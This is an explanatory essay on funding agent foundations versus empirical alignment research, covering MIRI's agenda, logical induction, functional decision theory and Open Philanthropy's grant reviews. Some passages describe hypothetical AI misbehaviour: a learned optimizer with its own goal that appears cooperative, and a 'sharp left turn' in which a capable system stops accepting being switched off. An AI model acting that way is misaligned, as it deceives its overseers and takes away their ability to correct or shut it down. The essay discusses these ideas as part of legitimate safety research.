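# Should funders keep supporting agent foundations research over empirical alignment work?

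## What is agent foundations research, and what are funders choosing between?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed the problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", an agent being any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models, while others do mathematics and philosophy. Grantmakers have disagreed since 2016 about one branch of that theoretical work, agent foundations. Few people want to fund only experiments or only theory, so the practical question is how to divide additional funding between them.

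In empirical alignment work, researchers train, test, inspect or monitor existing models to find and reduce unsafe behavior. Suppose a model is sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth. Researchers can count how often it does this on a fixed set of questions, change the training, and count again to measure progress.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agency, reasoning and decision-making are, done to help align advanced AI. It produces definitions, theorems and lists of open problems rather than scores. The program began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, where Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals,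 and a formal understanding of why anyone should be confident that they do. The work has since spread beyond MIRI. The *Agent Foundations* page on LessWrong, an online forum, lists fellowships, new mathematical papers and a 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Four problems about an ideal reasoner

The core of the 2014 agenda is called highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. Its aim is a complete, principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide, leaving aside at first whether any computer could run it. The agenda also covered how to build systems that accept correction and how to specify good goals, but those topics are not part of HRAD. Soares and Fallenstein divided HRAD into four problems.

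The first concerns an agent's model of a world that contains the agent. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an idealized predictor that considers every environment a computer program could generate, favors the simpler ones, and discards those that the data contradict. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards. In both theories, the reasoner sits outside the world and exchanges signals with it. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world, and nobody has said precisely what the right set of hypotheses is for a reasoner in that position. A related difficulty concerns goals. Suppose a designer asks a system for as much diamond as possible and defines diamond by its atoms. If the system comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs a way to identify the "atoms" in the new model.

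Decision theory, the second problem, is hard because the agent is a program. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, but to choose well it must work out what would happen if it took the others. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can fail when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose it found a proof that "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". It would then take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement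 would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

Standard causal reasoning also has trouble when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the two programs are bound to make the same move. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a theory should treat the copy, and how it should treat an opponent that matches the agent only 98% of the time.

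The third problem, logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but has not had time to work out. For example, an engineer may have the full blueprint of a complicated machine and still be unable to tell where a ball dropped into it will come out.

The last is trust in a more capable successor, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An AI system that improves itself, or builds a better system, cannot check in advance everything its successor will do, because a successor it could fully predict would not be smarter. It therefore needs general grounds for trust, and the natural candidate is that the successor reasons the same way and that this reasoning is sound. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for agents that rely on formal proof. No consistent formal system of sufficient strength can prove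 its own consistency, so such an agent cannot prove that a successor using the same logic is sound.

### How embedded agency regrouped them

Demski and Garrabrant later presented these puzzles as consequences of the fact that real agents are part of the world they act on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, may meet copies of herself, can alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. A theory of embedded agency would describe agents like Emmy, whereas existing theories such as AIXI describe agents like Alexei.

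Decision theory kept its own heading in this scheme. Logical uncertainty moved under "embedded world-models". Trust in successors moved under "robust delegation", which also included two topics from outside HRAD: learning human values and accepting correction. The fourth heading, "subsystem alignment", was new and covers the problem that a system searching a rich enough space of solutions may find one that is itself an optimizer, with its own goal and a reason to look cooperative. Of all these problems, this one most clearly resembles machine learning, where training is such a search. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four headings as separate, since they see them as parts of a single confusion.

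### A worked example: logical induction

Mathematicians often think a conjecture is probably true long before anyone proves it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the millionth digit of pi is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, because any statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

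*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces that impossible standard with a market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price of its share, so a price of 10 cents on "the millionth digit of pi is 7" means a probability of 10%. The reasoner posts new prices each day while a slow but reliable prover publishes theorems. In the standard example, the prover has published every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters by day n.

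Traders bet against the prices. A trader is a rule that takes the day and the price history and returns buy and sell orders. It counts as efficiently computable if working out the strategy for day n takes a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Most of the sentences are still unsettled, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. Write Tᵢ for the trade on day i and W for such an assignment. The trader exploits the market if the values

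W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), over all days n and all W still open on day n,

have a lower bound but no upper bound. In money terms, the trader risks a limited loss for unlimited profit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

A market fails the test if it prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day will have spent only a limited sum by the time the proof appears, and from then on gains 50 cents a day at no risk.

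The criterion says surprisingly little about any single price. The market could sell the millionth-digit share at 90 cents for a thousand days, and the traders who bet against it would make a finite profit, which the criterion allows. It rules out mistakes that traders can go on exploiting for ever. The guarantees are accordingly about the long run:

- The price of every sentence settles. Provable sentences end at $1, refutable ones at zero, and sentences that the axioms leave undecided end strictly in between. Together the final prices form a consistent set of probabilities.
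- If an efficient program can write out an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof takes to appear. The market picks up the pattern ahead of the prover.
- If the truth of an endless list of sentences looks random to every efficient method, prices approach the right frequency. For "this digit of pi is a 7" that is 10 cents. Were the price to stay at 8 cents, a trader could buy every share, collect $1 on about one in ten, and gain 2 cents a share on average without end.

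The proven version of the pi example uses digits at positions that grow by the Ackermann function, which increases so fast that no efficient trader is likely to keep up. Consecutive digits wouldn't work, because a trader has time to compute the nth digit by day n. For the millionth digit alone, the only guarantee is that the price ends at $1 or $0.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that such a market exists by giving an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm adds more of the possible traders to a single fund, with a budget for each and smaller stakes for those further down the list. It then finds prices at which the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. The fund's total gains therefore stay below $1, so neither the fund nor any trader in it ever exploits the market.

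Nobody could use this algorithm in practice. It finds its prices by brute force, trying one list of fractions after another and checking each against every combination of truth values for the relevant sentences. With k sentences there are 2ᵏ combinations, and the fund keeps growing. No computable formula can give the time it takes for the price of a theorem to get close to $1, either. Such a formula would make it possible to decide mechanically whether any given sentence has a proof, which logicians have shown is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

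### The case for doing this at all

Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to argue that an algorithm can be useful even if nobody can run it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, which was to build a tree of every possible continuation and search it backward from the end. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers could use the idea to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. On this view, practical reasoning approximates logical induction as a chess program approximates a search of the full tree. MIRI (2016), announcing the logical induction paper, made a similar comparison with Solomonoff's theory, which it credited with inspiring practical ways of combining many models' predictions.

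Proponents argue that advanced AI will have enormous effects and that, past some level of capability, people may be unable to step in and correct it. They say designers who lack a theory of what a reasoning system is doing will make mistakes they cannot see, and tests will miss some of them. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to produce an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. Proponents conclude that if even a small error in a far more capable system could be catastrophic, people should understand such systems before building them.

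Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory, and that early work may turn out to be irrelevant. The larger gap is that their argument supports *some* deep understanding of AI systems but doesn't show that a theory of ideal agents is the kind designers need. In chess, the ideal and the working program shared a structure, the game tree. It is an open question whether ideal reasoners share enough structure with real AI systems, and much of the funding dispute depends on the answer.

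Agent foundations is only part of theoretical alignment research, which also includes learning theory, complexity theory and formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification). Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification was crucial but left it out of their agenda because plenty of people already worked on it. MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and planned to give it about half of its research time. MIRI began using the name "Agent Foundations" then to distinguish its first agenda from the new one, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Funders also treat the categories differently, so a large grant for verification or complexity theory is weak evidence of demand for agent foundations.

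The dispute over where the next dollar should go is about three criteria: tractability, relevance to deep learning, and neglectedness. Agent foundations research is tractable if researchers can make real progress on its problems in the time available. It is relevant to deep learning if its results would apply to neural networks, which acquire their behavior through training rather than from a written design. It is neglected if it would go unfunded without a given funder's support.

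## What did Open Philanthropy and MIRI conclude about the research?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, organized its own extensive review of whether agent foundations research was worth funding. It did so because few people outside MIRI knew the subject well enough to judge it.

### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all in highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with programs that reason about computations like their own. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours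 on the agenda as a whole.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a theorem prover, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisors thought the overall output looked like one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing risk from AI.

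MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, said afterwards that he had given one paper an 8% chance of striking outside reviewers as good, and another a 20% chance. The proof in the first paper had taken less than a week. Soares valued an earlier observation by Scott Garrabrant, the papers' main author, which led to logical induction. Garrabrant had noticed that a reasoner should learn both from the logical links between mathematical claims and from their resemblance to claims already proved, but that the obvious way to get either ability ruled out the other.

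The prediction is a weak defense, because MIRI expected the same reaction whether or not it had made progress. The choice of papers is a better defense. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to see what an extra hire would contribute, and MIRI had not yet written up logical induction, which it considered its most impressive result. Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of logical induction, but no outside reviewer did.

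Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but decided on a single grant of $500,000. It was unsure of its verdict, partly because Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. It made the grant partly to fund research and partly to recognize MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem and to bring more people into the field.

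The advisors agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Half of that period has passed, and deep learning is still the leading method. When MIRI polled its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away, in about 2032. Neural networks have since begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics. The scenario in which the advisors expected the least from agent foundations now looks the most likely.

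### Dewey's 10%

Dewey published his own reasoning in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced system whose reasoning they could not describe. But he doubted whether HRAD would provide such a description.

He put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix its faults. He thought that if such theories were going to apply to advanced systems, some of them should already apply to existing ones. Approximations of the theories might also require too much computation, or lose the properties that made the theories attractive. Few AI researchers had become advocates of HRAD, although several had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify good goals.

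Because of these doubts, Dewey gave about a 20% chance that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He halved that to 10% after accounting for the other research. The main alternative was training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and he was about 75% confident that this kind of work was more promising. Such a system would not have to copy human judgment perfectly, since even a rough model of people includes the fact that they don't want to be killed. If the lack of a deeper theory caused problems, he expected some of them to appear early, in systems too weak to do great harm.

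He still favored paying for some HRAD work. Other funders were unlikely to support it, so Open Philanthropy's money would have made a difference if the work turned out to matter. But he thought most of the value of safety grants at the time came from drawing capable people into the field, and HRAD drew few. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether he was wrong, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

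Soares replied that the danger lay in early design choices that look small but make the finished system very hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to end text strings in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing their length, which still causes security holes. He did not think an AI system needed a proof of safety before anyone ran it. He thought the most likely failures were that a careful team would get stuck before building advanced AI, or would see that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it. He offered Shannon, Turing and Bayes as models of useful theory because their ideas help engineers recognize which tools suit a problem.

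That role is more modest and more believable than providing a complete description of a reasoning system. But it gives little reason to change Dewey's 25%, because none of the examples came from HRAD. A reader of the exchange raised a stronger objection to the last step, from 20% to 10%. The reader argued that the rival approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

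### Why one review led to $3.75 million

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had decided against giving in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research.

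Most of the advisors' arguments still supported skepticism, and one favorable opinion after several lukewarm ones is weak evidence of what experts think on average. But Open Philanthropy was asking whether the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. For a long shot, it matters a great deal whether any well-qualified outsider sees the value, and now one did. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

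The review was better evidence that the mathematics was good than that it would be useful in real AI systems, which Dewey mainly doubted. The grant was also for general support, and MIRI had begun moving its main effort to a separate, engineering-heavy program that same year. Much of the money that logical induction helped attract may therefore have paid for work other than agent foundations.

### Was the decision theory good philosophy?

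Dewey considered one reason to discount the AI researchers' lack of interest in HRAD. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance, mainly from talking to a few philosophers who had studied it. Yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. If philosophers could overlook good work because its authors were outsiders, computer scientists might be doing the same with HRAD.

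The theory in question is functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Soares set out in 2017. Causal decision theory, the standard rival, has an agent ask what its act would cause. FDT has it ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output everywhere that anyone runs the procedure, including inside a copy or a predictor. Write U for the agent's utility and "do" for setting something by hand in a model of the world. The two rules are then:

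- Causal decision theory: choose the act a that maximizes E[U | do(act = a)].
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E[U | do(output of my decision procedure = a)].

Causal decision theory and FDT give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000 in a clear box, and has put $1 million in an opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the clear one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the money is already in place. On average, agents who do so get $11,000, and agents who take only the opaque box get $990,000. FDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's choice.

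In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill described a case in which this reasoning looks much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and nothing in it otherwise. The agent can see a bomb in Left and a note from the predictor saying she predicted Right. The agent is the only person remaining in the universe, so reputation doesn't matter. Under FDT, the agent should still take Left, even though the agent will burn to death.

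FDT's defenders reply that the example covers only an outcome that almost never happens. An agent disposed to take Left meets a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent disposed to take Right almost always pays $100. Judged in advance, the first disposition is better unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill answers that an agent who can see exactly what each act will bring should choose the better outcome. He also objects that there may be no fact about which procedure a physical object is running. For example, a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none could be computing different sums, or the same sums in a different notation.

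Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He published his criticisms in 2018. In one of his cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have one, even though he already exists. Schwarz thought that FDT conflated two separate questions, which kind of agent it is best to be and which act it is best to choose.

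This record only partly fits Dewey's premise. Schwarz thought that the way the paper was written and argued had hurt its reception, but he also thought the theory was wrong. The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, published a defense of FDT by Ben Levinstein and Soares in 2020. FDT is a serious but disputed position. Schwarz's distinction somewhat favors FDT when the question is how to design an AI system, because a designer does choose what kind of agent to build.

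The analogy with philosophy is therefore little help to a funder. Philosophers had substantive reasons for holding back, and computer scientists may have had such reasons too. Dewey's 10% does not depend on the premise, since he had already decided that HRAD lacked the kind of expert support he saw for the decision theory.

### MIRI's own verdict

MIRI's best-known admission of failure concerns a program it began in 2017, separate from its agent foundations research. The mostly secret program sought workable foundations for AI that did not rely on the methods used to train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", but he did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Agent foundations research continued alongside it, and MIRI named two theoretical projects as its most interesting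 public work of 2020: Cartesian frames (a new way of dividing agent from environment) and infra-Bayesianism (reasoning when the truth may lie outside one's hypotheses).

The decision that did affect agent foundations came in January 2024, when MIRI announced that policy and public communication would take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. One staff member recorded a dissent, arguing that research was the work MIRI was best placed to do.

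In June MIRI announced that it was parting with the agent foundations team, whose members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team for "stellar work" in the same announcement. In a later discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, called the team "a slam dunk at the time", while stressing that this was his own opinion. He pointed to the influence of the team's ideas on later discussions of agency but gave no measure of it.

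MIRI's concern was that agent foundations research was running out of time, not that it addressed the wrong problem. That concern does not favor empirical research, since MIRI was also pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and moved its effort to policy. A donor who accepted MIRI's whole argument would probably fund neither kind of research.

A donor can also reject the forecast or be less confident in it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighing each possible arrival date for advanced AI by its probability and by how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived then. On this approach, slow research keeps some value as long as later dates remain plausible.

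### Could AI systems finish the work?

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even on short timelines, a badly incomplete research agenda can still guide AI systems once they are able to do research. The better people understand a line of work by then, the better they can direct AI systems to extend it, and the less they have to rely on the AI's judgment about what to study. He singled out agent foundations and decision theory as fields where partial progress now could matter for this reason.

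Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputed how far this holds. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to assign AI systems to work on the agenda, and that the heads of AI companies won't do so if they don't respect it. John Wentworth answered that outsiders could use the models that companies sell. Lucas Teixeira expected the companies to keep most of their computing power for their own projects. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make such research ten times less useful, because time spent on it is taken from safety work on existing systems. He also worried that a mistaken agenda could mislead the AI systems working on it.

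AI's record in mathematics has since made Nesov's argument much stronger. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on an AI proof that human experts had managed to unpack. On November 20, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and has passed several independent checks. If agent foundations researchers can state a problem that precisely, they now have good reason to expect AI to help with it.

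Much of the field's difficulty comes before there is a precise statement to prove. The Riemann hypothesis had one from the start, but nobody has an agreed definition of what it means for a deterministic program to consider an action it will not take. Soares's account of the 2016 papers is similar. He said the proof took days and the hard part was noticing what a good reasoner lacked. Readability also matters, because the original argument for HRAD was that designers should understand what they are building. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages. A proof like that could certify a property of an AI system without giving designers that understanding.

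Here, an AI researcher would need to be good at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and the evidence on that skill is much less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and ten safety researchers scored them. The final test had 92 pairs on which one researcher had a confident and clear preference. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were within the range of chance.

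The gap may be smaller than it looks. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals with each other, so the right answers are partly a matter of opinion. Models also tended to favor whichever proposal best answered the question it was written for, even though they were instructed not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. All the proposals were for empirical work, so the result applies to theoretical work only by analogy.

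Two further studies compared models' choices with those of machine learning researchers. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose between possible next steps for published projects and agreed with the papers' authors 45% to 67.5% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers researchers later published. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This raises a problem for Nesov's plan, in which people supply a direction and AI systems turn it into workable research.

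For now, Nesov's argument supports paying people to turn the field's confusions into exact questions more than paying them to prove new theorems. MIRI's worry about time applies mainly to the first task, because AI systems haven't yet shown they can do it.

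## Is this theory needed for AI built with deep learning?

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisors on the MIRI review, argued that alignment researchers should prepare for AI built with methods that already existed. He called such a system "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning one that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new discovery about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to make such a system safe.

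Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, because learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had done surprisingly well against programs whose designers tried to spell out how to think. He thought the chance was much higher if AGI came soon, and guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth about ten times as much in that case.

He then argued that waiting would teach researchers little. If AGI requires no new ideas, building it won't give researchers the ideas they lack for alignment. They don't know which design will lead to AGI, but they can work on the most likely one. If that design has a one-in-five chance, knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most five times as productive. If AGI did need a new idea, it would probably still use many known techniques, so much of the work would still apply.

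Some MIRI researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that this is hard to establish, because doing so requires ruling out every solution anyone might find. If it were true, people would need to know soon so they could agree not to build such systems.

This argument is about which systems to study, and it doesn't favor experiments over theory. Christiano wrote at the time that researchers needed some good ideas before they would know what experiments to run. The argument does count against theory that would only help someone design a reasoner from scratch.

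Christiano's forecast has held up well. In *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the field, Richard Ngo writes that AGI is now much closer and that nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence along the way. But Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, thinks Christiano and MIRI both made the mistake of treating an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AGI from scratch. Such an understanding could also help align a neural network that a company would have built without it. This is now the main argument for agent foundations, and it holds only if a theory of agents describes the networks that training produces.

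### Does intelligence have a simple theory?

Ngo used to doubt that this theory was needed for AI built with deep learning. In September 2018 he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view he was questioning, and *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, notes that the topic comes up whenever people discuss the value of HRAD. He compared momentum, which has a precise equation that physicists can prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write a short equation for it because it depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to resemble momentum, but Ngo expected it to resemble fitness, since human minds and neural networks are both messy.

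Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, replied that a simple general theory can exist even when the details are messy, just as a theory of planets can be much simpler than a description of the Earth. She also thought that deep learning looked mysterious because the field was young, and pointed out that people built cannons before Newton. Another participant answered that better algorithms are often more complicated than worse ones, as with fast methods for multiplying matrices, so a highly capable mind might have no simple description.

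Abram Demski of MIRI said his view didn't depend on this question, because he thought people need to understand rationality whether or not it turns out to be tidy. A critic then listed three things that MIRI seemed to believe. Demski agreed that people can learn more about ideal agents, somewhat agreed that this would help them build AI they understand better, and disagreed that the results would come in time to matter. He was closer to thinking that existing ways of building AI were so unpromising that a long shot was worth taking. This matters more to a funder than the analogy with fitness, because it makes the case for the theory depend on how badly other approaches are going.

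Ngo has since reversed his position and now endorses something close to the realism he criticized. He argues that the best scientific theories looked impossibly simple before anyone found them, and that they are the best examples of the kind of knowledge alignment needs, which holds far outside the conditions in which people discovered it. He accepts that no one has found a simple theory for some subjects, and that as an agent foundations researcher he has a stake in the conclusion.

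His reasons come mostly from the history of science and his disappointment with other alignment work. He cites no result connecting ideal agents with neural networks. In the discussion of his retrospective, an early contributor to agent foundations, whose main result underlies a paper on cooperation between programs, said the field had little connection to the AI systems now in development. He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

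### The argument that experiments miss the hard parts

The case for theory becomes stronger if experiments on existing models can't settle the most important question. Soares argued in 2022 that an AI system's capabilities will at some point generalize much further than its alignment, which he calls a "sharp left turn". Suppose a company trains a system in many simulated environments, where it follows instructions and lets its operators switch it off. Then the system becomes general enough to master physics and biotechnology without special training. Soares expects its reasoning skills to carry over to the new domains, but its willingness to be switched off to disappear.

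Soares's analogy for this is human evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, and it produced humans who enjoy food and sex. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. Soares thinks capable systems converge on the same accurate ways of thinking because many kinds of training reward them. But a system can apply that thinking to almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes it toward the goal its designers intended.

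In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed a series of research proposals and concluded that most assumed this problem away. For instance, training a system to be truthful leaves open how to keep it truthful after the jump. A tool that reads a model's knowledge might stop working just when the model invents new concepts.

The argument depends on such a jump happening and on alignment not surviving it. One researcher replied that the proposals ignored this scenario because their proponents thought it unlikely. Ngo credits Christiano with correctly predicting that capability would rise more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. AI systems have also progressed from chatting to doing alignment research for up to 48 hours at a time without an obvious jump of the kind Soares describes. Soares said in 2022 that he might change his mind if AI passed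 some capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify which ones. He also conceded that, under his model, people who doubt it are likely to keep doubting it until it is too late.

Even if Soares is right, his argument isn't for agent foundations in particular. He strongly endorsed more work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside trained networks, though he doubted it would be enough. He praised one proposal, John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, for addressing the actual problem.

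In December 2024, Wentworth, an independent researcher, made a related complaint about the field, comparing it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his view, researchers choose problems on which they can show progress, funders and newcomers reward that progress, and hardly anyone keeps working on the problems that could prove fatal. This is a plausible account of how researchers behave, but it also applies to agent foundations, where a theorem about an idealized agent can be attractive because someone knows how to prove it.

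Wentworth bets that different minds looking at the same world will tend to form the same concepts. Suppose a coin with an unknown bias is flipped a thousand times. Once an observer knows the bias, the first 500 flips carry no further information about the last 500. The observer can also estimate the bias well from either half alone. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call a hidden variable "natural" if it at least approximately has both properties. They proved that, under these conditions, two reasoners who make the same predictions will have hidden variables that translate into each other.

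If a network's concepts are natural in this sense, people could find its version of "diamond" or "human" and perhaps direct the system toward it. This depends on whether trained networks meet the conditions closely enough and whether the concepts that matter for safety are natural. The bias of a coin is clearly a natural concept, but it is unclear whether "what the operators would want" is one. Soares praised the aim of this approach but had doubts about the approach itself.

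Kosoy wants guarantees. Her learning-theoretic agenda describes an agent as something that learns, and asks how much it loses by not knowing its environment from the start. For an environment μ, the loss is

regret(μ) = (expected reward of the best policy in μ) − (expected reward of the agent in μ).

A theorem might show that regret stays small in every environment in a large class. Kosoy hopes to extend such results to agents that learn what people want, so that a proof would cover situations nobody can safely test. The real world may lie outside the class, and she developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with that. Her case requires real training to satisfy the theorems' assumptions and the bounds to be tight enough to be useful for a system of realistic size. Nobody has shown either for a large neural network. Soares thinks that seeking provable safety guarantees for AGI is "silly". So a donor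 who accepts the hard-parts argument still has to choose among theorists who disagree about what a solution would look like.

### Can a theory of agents do without experiments?

Researchers can use experiments to find out when they are wrong, and critics often say that agent foundations has no substitute for this. In a 2025 essay on LessWrong, the agent foundations researcher Alex Altair accepted this description and defended the approach. He wrote that it was "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to his work. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He thinks existing models don't show the behavior in question. He also believes that researchers already have the facts they need about how computation and learning algorithms work, but don't yet understand what follows from them. His model is Alan Turing, who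 worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

A comment on the essay criticized its choice of example, arguing that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may be unusual in having such a clean theory. The commenter also pointed out that partial agents are easy to find. Humans and language models are both examples, and anyone can test language models cheaply. If a theory explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous system, which will probably resemble them more than it resembles an ideal reasoner.

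Another reader listed ideas that began with thought rather than data, including Einstein's relativity and Turing's machines. They added that most experiments also come to nothing, so a low success rate doesn't count against theory in particular. The commenter replied that physicists later tested relativity, and that those tests were the reason to believe it.

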